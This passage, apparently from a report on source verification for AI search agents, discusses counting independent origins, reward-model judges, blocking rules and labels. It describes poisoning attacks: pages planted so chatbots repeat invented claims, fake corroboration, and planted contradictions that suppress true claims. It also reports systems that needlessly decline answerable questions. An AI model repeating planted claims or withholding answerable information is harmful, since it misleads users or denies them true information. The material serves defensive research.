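Ray later tested how many sources it takes for AI tools to repeat a false update. In January 2026 she published an article about another invented update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews repeated it, although her site was the only source. AI Overviews also linked the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024, which made the false story look better supported. ChatGPT repeated the claim too, but noted that it didn't match Google's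 official communications. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to spread it.

People can also fake this appearance of support. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website, presented as belonging to a US think tank, that published a hundred unsigned "reports" in nine days, apparently to influence chatbots. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher who investigated the site, an advertising firm created it and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts.

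### A procedure for an agent

An agent could combine these rules in five steps.

1. Open each report, confirm that it states the claim, and save a dated copy. A New York Times study that Ray cites found that 56 per cent of accurate AI Overviews linked to pages that didn't fully support the answer.
2. Follow links, credits and quotations back to the most original source available. Also work out who would have first-hand knowledge if the claim were true, and look there directly.
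3. Grade the source and the claim separately. Use F for an unknown source, and give a claim a 1 only when independent origins confirm it.
4. Group the reports by origin and count the groups. Keep secondary reports that contain something new, but don't count them as further origins.
5. Record the origins, any conflicts between them, and every report that the agent couldn't trace. State the likelihood and the confidence separately.

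The fourth step needs a rule for untraced reports. If an agent treated each one as a separate origin, an attacker could create false origins by leaving out credits. A cautious agent could count all untraced reports as at most one origin, although some may be real first-hand accounts.

Following this procedure in Ray's first example, the agent would grade both blogs F because it knows nothing about them. Google would know first-hand about its own update, so the agent would look for an announcement from Google and find none. It would then grade the claim 5 and report that two pages describe an update, that neither leads to an original source, and that Google hasn't announced it.

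An analyst who followed the procedure would have counted the hundred reports from Curveball as one source and had less confidence in the claim, but would still have needed another way to learn that he was lying.

### Training a model to check for shared origins

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) turned a similar procedure into an automatic test. A language model judge reads a question, the documents a search agent retrieved, and the agent's answer with its citations. It then runs up to six checks in order, stopping at the first failure. One check is whether the cited pages trace back to at least two separate origins.

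The researchers examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed an automatic check for correctness.

| Check | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|
| The main claim cites a relevant document | 23 |
| At least two cited documents support it | 4 |
| The support comes from at least two origins | 85 |
| The answer doesn't overlook a conflict between sources | 32 |
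| It summarises agreement fairly, or says which source claims what | 25 |
| It gives more weight to better evidence | 2 |
| Passed every check | 85 |

A third of these correct answers cited several pages but lacked two independent origins. When the researchers counted websites instead of origins, almost every answer passed. The data are mostly in Chinese and come from one service, so the share may differ elsewhere.

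Zhao and colleagues then trained small models as judges and tested them on 1,160 cases. The best one, with 4 billion parameters, chose the correct final result from seven options in 83.9 per cent of cases, up from 38.3 per cent before training. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much larger model without this training, reached 86.6 per cent but wrote 6.4 times as much text per judgement. On the check for separate origins alone, the small judge scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms.

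These scores don't show how well the judge would detect an attacker's fake corroboration. The researchers built the cases from real search results. When a case needed independent support that the results lacked, they added a document written to supply it, and the correct label counted that document as a separate origin. The training cases came from the same process, so the judge learned to accept a well-written fake as a second source. The judge also uses only the retrieved text and details such as the site and date, and Bara proved that this information can't always reveal where reports came from. Human experts removed from the test 332 cases in which they disagreed with the AI models that had checked the labels.

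The researchers also used the small judge as a reward model, using its scores to train Qwen3-8B to write better-supported answers from fixed search results. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions. The share that passed at least the first four checks rose from 19 to 40 per cent. The number that failed the check for separate origins also rose, from 123 to 172, because far more answers had enough citations to reach it. Among the answers that reached the check, failures fell from 43 to 35 per cent. The model wasn't allowed to search again, so it couldn't add a second origin when the search results contained only one.

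### What a reporter can do that an agent can't

According to guidance from the Online News Association, many reporters forget to ask a source, "How do you know that?" A senior official may have jumped to a conclusion or relied on a subordinate's unverified account. The answer can also reveal a shared origin that no document mentions, for instance when two officials heard a claim from the same colleague. A search agent usually can't question the author of a web page. Even if it could phone the author, it might get the number from a false customer-service page like those in the Dark Sourcery campaign.

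The exceptions to the two-source rule also depend on relationships that agents lack. The BBC trusts its correspondents because it knows how they work. A Reuters supervisor can require a reporter to identify an anonymous source, and a named source has a reputation to lose. An agent may know only a site's name and past pages, and a site owner who publishes a lie can open another site the next day.

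Agents can observe a few things for themselves. Reuters considers its own journalist or camera generally the best source for an event they witnessed, and an agent can likewise run a program to see whether it works or look up a company in an official register. But agents can't check most questions about recent events this way. Ray recognised the false Google update partly because a real one would have filled her inbox with messages while she was away, and Perplexity could not have learned that her inbox was quiet from any page it retrieved.

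## Flagging claims with one origin, and the true information this costs

An agent may trace every report it can find of a claim and still reach only one origin. That origin could be a lie, a mistake, or the only honest account of a real event, and the agent can't tell which by counting origins. Developers therefore have to decide in advance how the agent will treat such claims.

| Treatment | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
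|---|---|---|
| Block it | It does no harm, unless an attacker fakes a second origin | Users don't get it from the agent unless a second origin appears |
| Delay it | Someone may expose it in the meantime, or an attacker may plant support for it | It arrives late |
| Lower its weight | Better-supported claims can outvote it, but it still wins if it has no competition | It can lose to a popular error |
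| Pass it on with a label | It reaches the user with a warning | It reaches the user at once, with the same warning |

Giving less weight to claims with one origin helps least on obscure subjects. An agent would still have chosen Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking at any weight above zero, because no other page ranked the contestants.

### What counting rules let through

Metales and colleagues tested blocking rules in their simulated news stream. Half of the true claims came from a single chain of copied reports, 30 per cent from two separate chains and 20 per cent from three. The table gives the percentage of claims each rule accepted. The judge in the last two rows is simulated and is right 90 per cent of the time.

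| Rule | True claims | Lies with ten exact copies | Lies with ten reworded copies | Lies from two coordinated sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first report | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Require three reports | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Require two chains | 50 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| Require the judge's approval | 90 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Require two chains and approval | 44 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Requiring three reports was the worst rule against copying. It accepted every copied lie and rejected three-quarters of the true claims. It stopped the coordinated lies only because each had two reports, and an attacker who knew the rule could publish a third.

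Requiring two chains blocks truths that only one outlet carries, so the rule loses more truths when these are more common. It accepted 80 per cent of all truths when single-chain claims made up 20 per cent of them, 50 per cent when they made up 50 per cent, and 22 per cent when they made up 80 per cent. It also accepted 43 to 46 per cent of copied lies. These runs assumed a slightly better copy detector than the one used for the table.

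Better copy detection doesn't recover the true claims that the two-chain rule rejects. In tests with detectors on real articles, the rule accepted only 10 per cent of reworded lies, but still only 50 per cent of true claims. It accepted 45 per cent of lies whose copies contained invented details and 99 per cent of coordinated lies.

Adding the two-chain rule to the simulated judge blocked a few more copied lies, but also about half of the truths the judge would otherwise have accepted. As a result, the share of accepted claims that were false rose from 4 to 6 per cent.

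### New findings

A new finding has one origin until someone else replicates or observes it. In the Dark Sourcery case, other security companies had also seen the technique, but the list of targeted brands came only from Vigilance. An agent that blocked single-origin claims could have described the scam but could not have told a customer that their airline was on the list.

The simulation by Metales and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much true information is lost. It included 100 genuine updates to facts that the learning model already knew. The model learned 98 per cent of them when it accepted every report and 53 per cent when it required two chains. When a real language model replaced the counting rule as judge, the learning model picked up only 15 to 38 per cent of the updates, depending on the judge, because judges tend to reject claims that contradict their own training.

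### Breaking news

In the first minutes after an event, both true and false reports may have only one origin. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before any official information was available. The first report of the shooting also had no corroboration when it appeared.

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* gives some idea of how long an agent would have to wait. The study followed 330 rumours about nine news events on Twitter. Most of the true ones were confirmed within two hours of the first post, while false ones typically took about 14 hours to debunk. After a short delay, an agent would therefore be able to release many true reports while still holding back most false ones.

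The absence of confirmation also becomes informative. Suppose half of all rumours are true, 60 per cent of the true ones get confirmation within two hours, and no false ones do. The chance that a rumour is true if it still has no confirmation after two hours is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1} \approx 0.29$$

This works only when other reporters are looking into the story, as they were for these nine events. It also fails if an attacker supplies the confirmation.

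Skipping the delay is risky because breaking news is unusually easy to exploit. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 claims on subjects with little or no reliable information online and published a web page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The breaking-news claims were invented details about real events, such as that the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. For these claims, the odds that an answer would include or link to the planted page were about 3.6 times the average across the five kinds of subject tested. The researchers suggest that search systems' preference for recent pages may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

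### Local outlets and small languages

A second outlet may take much longer to report a true local story. In September 2022 the North Shore Leader, a weekly on Long Island, questioned a sudden rise in the reported wealth of George Santos, a candidate for the US Congress. *There's nothing new about the media's failure to expose George Santos* (Kennedy, 2022) says the paper published some key details of his lies before the November election, but larger news organisations ignored them. The New York Times began its own series on 19 December. Santos had already won by the time other outlets picked up the story, according to PBS NewsHour's *Small local paper uncovered and reported George Santos scandal before November election*.

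A voter whose agent required two news organisations to report a claim before passing it on would have learned about Santos roughly three months late, after the vote. If the wealth figures came from his official disclosures, as seems likely, the agent could have checked them there without waiting for a second newspaper. Checking the original record can therefore confirm some true claims that a two-outlet rule would block.

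The same problem probably affects languages with few news outlets, because there are fewer reporters to make a second observation and fewer pages for an agent to find. Metales and colleagues used only English articles, so their data don't measure the loss in these languages. A place with one newspaper would resemble their 80 per cent case, in which the two-chain rule blocked nearly four in five true claims.

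### Recovering an answer that only a minority knows

A claim with several independent supporters can also be outvoted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to recover such answers. They ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than the group predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

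Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most people to get it wrong.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, and 90 per cent would say yes if it were, but 60 per cent would say yes even if it were not. Everyone knows these percentages and initially considers both situations equally likely. Each person then treats their own answer as weak evidence.

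1. Someone who says yes puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.6$. They therefore predict that $0.6\times90 + 0.4\times60 = 78$ per cent of people will say yes.
2. Someone who says no puts that probability at $0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.2$, and predicts that $0.2\times90 + 0.8\times60 = 66$ per cent will say yes.
3. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60 per cent say yes and 40 per cent say no. The average prediction for yes is $0.6\times78 + 0.4\times66 \approx 73$ per cent, which leaves 27 per cent for no.
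4. "No" received 40 per cent when the group expected 27, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

If Philadelphia were the capital, 90 per cent would say yes, more than the average prediction of about 77 per cent, so the method's answer would be yes. In a real test with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a third answered correctly, compared with a prediction of 23 per cent, according to an interview with McCoy relayed by RetailWire.

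Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. Art prices show how a majority vote can suppress expert knowledge. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25 per cent of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

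A search agent can't apply the method to web pages, because a page states a claim without predicting how many other pages will agree. An author may write that "most people wrongly believe" something, but attackers can write that too, and DenialRAG's planted documents already name the correct answer in order to reject it. Copying would also distort the result. A false claim that would normally appear on 5 per cent of pages becomes surprisingly popular if an attacker raises its share to 40 per cent. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might manipulate the result with dishonest predictions, and suggest a scoring system that rewards honest ones, but people who write anonymous web pages have no such incentive.

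Language models could supply the missing predictions. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated them from how often models had agreed on earlier questions. They proved that, in their setting, the surprisingly popular method is no better on average than a majority vote at making the correct answer stand out. They attribute this to capable models sharing fewer of the systematic biases that the method corrects in people. The proof assumes that models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which isn't true of agents misled by the same page. The method still wouldn't help those agents, because it can only recover an answer that some of them know.

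### When to wait for a second origin

Whether an agent should wait depends on what it is about to do with the claim. It should demand a second origin when the expected harm of acting on a falsehood exceeds the expected cost of waiting:

$$pH > (1-p)L + s$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the claim is false, $H$ the harm from acting on it if it is false, $L$ the loss from acting late if it is true, and $s$ the resources used to search further.

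Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads on one website that a supplier's factory has closed. The agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that this is false. If the factory really has closed, a day's delay costs the company $1,000, because other customers will buy up the remaining stock elsewhere. A further search costs $5. The expected cost of waiting is $0.7 \times 1{,}000 + 5 = 705$ dollars.

| Action | Harm if the claim is false | Expected harm of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Choice |
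|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve stock elsewhere, with a cancellation fee | $200 | $60 | $705 | Act now |
| Permanently cancel the supplier's contract | $50,000 | $15,000 | $705 | Wait |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the right choice differs because the company can undo a reservation cheaply. The agent should wait rather than act when $p$, the probability that the claim is false, exceeds $(L+s)/(H+L)$. With these figures, that threshold is 84 per cent for making the reservation and about 2 per cent for cancelling the contract.

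Irreversible actions don't always justify waiting. If one sensor reports a gas leak, evacuating the building may mean losing a day's work for good, but waiting for a second sensor could lead to deaths. Here $L$ is far larger than $H$.

The rule assumes that waiting will settle the question. If a further search would expose only half of false claims, the benefit of waiting falls by half, to $7,500 in the contract example, which still justifies the delay. A second origin may also never appear, and an agent without a deadline would then block the claim while appearing only to delay it. An agent with a deadline could pass the decision to a person when time runs out, or take a smaller, reversible step.

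The harm also depends on how many agents act together. One company can pause an order and resume it the next day, but if a thousand companies pause at once, the supplier might go bankrupt and be unable to resume any of the orders. An organisation that runs many agents should therefore set $H$ for all of them together.

### Declining to answer

An agent that only answers questions can wait by declining to answer. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that does this when retrieved passages conflict. A small model rates how strongly each passage supports each possible answer. The system combines these ratings into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, counting part of any conflict between passages as extra uncertainty. It answers directly if the score is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if the score is from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines if the score is 0.65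 or above.

The researchers compared it with an ordinary RAG system and two that check their own retrieval. One test used ambiguous questions with unreliable or contradictory passages. The other used questions that combine several facts, with passages that don't conflict. The figures are percentages of replies.

| System | Unsupported claims, ambiguous questions | Declined, ambiguous questions | Declined, questions without conflict |
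|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Self-RAG | 52.1 | 18.4 | 8.4 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3 | 25.1 | 12.5 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8 | 39.2 | 5.2 |

EvidentialRAG mostly declined to answer when the evidence was poor, but it failed to hold back on about 32 per cent of the questions where it should have. About 27 per cent of its refusals and non-committal replies were to questions that the evidence could answer. It took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG.

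When Hossain and colleagues raised the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80, refusals on the ambiguous questions fell from 39.2 to 28.4 per cent and unsupported claims fell from 34.8 to 32.1 per cent, though the system explained conflicts slightly less often. The default setting may therefore have withheld some answers for little benefit.

EvidentialRAG doesn't detect when sources share an origin, and copies can make it more confident. If one page supports an answer but leaves an uncertainty of 0.5, the system would give a cautious reply. If it also retrieves an identical copy, its formula multiplies the two uncertainties and gets $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which is low enough for a direct answer. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding provenance as future work. Until then, the system would need a separate tool to detect copies before it combines the evidence.

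An attacker can also use such a system to suppress a true claim. If one page strongly supports the truth, with an uncertainty of 0.1, the system answers directly. If the attacker plants an equally strong page that contradicts it, the uncertainty rises to

$$0.1\times0.1 + 0.6\times(0.9\times0.9) \approx 0.50$$

where 0.6 is the share of conflict that the system converts into uncertainty. It then presents the matter as disputed. That is a reasonable response to two equally credible pages, but it lets one planted page cast doubt on a truth with a single origin.

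### Labels and what readers do with them

A label keeps the claim available, so the agent should word the label to report what it found without implying that the claim is false. *GroundedGEO* (2026), an audit method for AI-generated rankings, has suitable categories for claims that an independent source supports, claims that only the publisher makes about itself, and claims with no support in the collected evidence. The last category means only that evidence is missing. For the battery maker's press release, a useful label would be "The manufacturer says so; no independent test found".

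Current assistants seldom give such warnings. Guerra and colleagues found 149 answers that repeated their invented claims, each supported by a single page. Only 40 of these answers (27 per cent) contained any warning or expression of doubt. The share was 16 per cent when the user asked neutrally and 41 per cent when the user sounded sceptical. Because all the claims were false, the test doesn't show how often assistants attach warnings to true claims with one origin.

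Labels can also disappear when one agent reports to another, as warnings about missing provenance often did in Wang and Mannby's tests. The software that passes messages between agents should therefore carry the label separately from the text, the same way it would carry a lineage record.

How people respond to a single-origin label is still unknown. Guerra and colleagues measured whether assistants give warnings, and Hossain and colleagues measured what their system answered, but neither study tested readers' reactions. Readers might check the claim, ignore the label or take it as a sign that the claim is false, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a note about shared sources. If most readers reacted as Gemini did, labelling would lose nearly as much true information as blocking.
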